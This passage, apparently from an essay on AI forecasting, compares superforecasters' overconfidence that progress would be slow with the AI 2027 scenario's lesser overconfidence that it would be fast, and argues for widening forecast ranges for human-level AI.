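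So over the same few years, the institute's forecasters were too confident that progress would be slow, and *AI 2027* was too confident, though less so, that it would be fast. The superforecasters made the more serious error. They gave the Olympiad result a 2% chance, which implies that they would be right about 49 times in 50, though they were less sure on the other three questions. Neither group had much reason to be so sure. For someone who now holds a 90% range of 2030 to 2040 for human-level AI, this record is a better reason to widen the range at both ends than to simply move it earlier or later.
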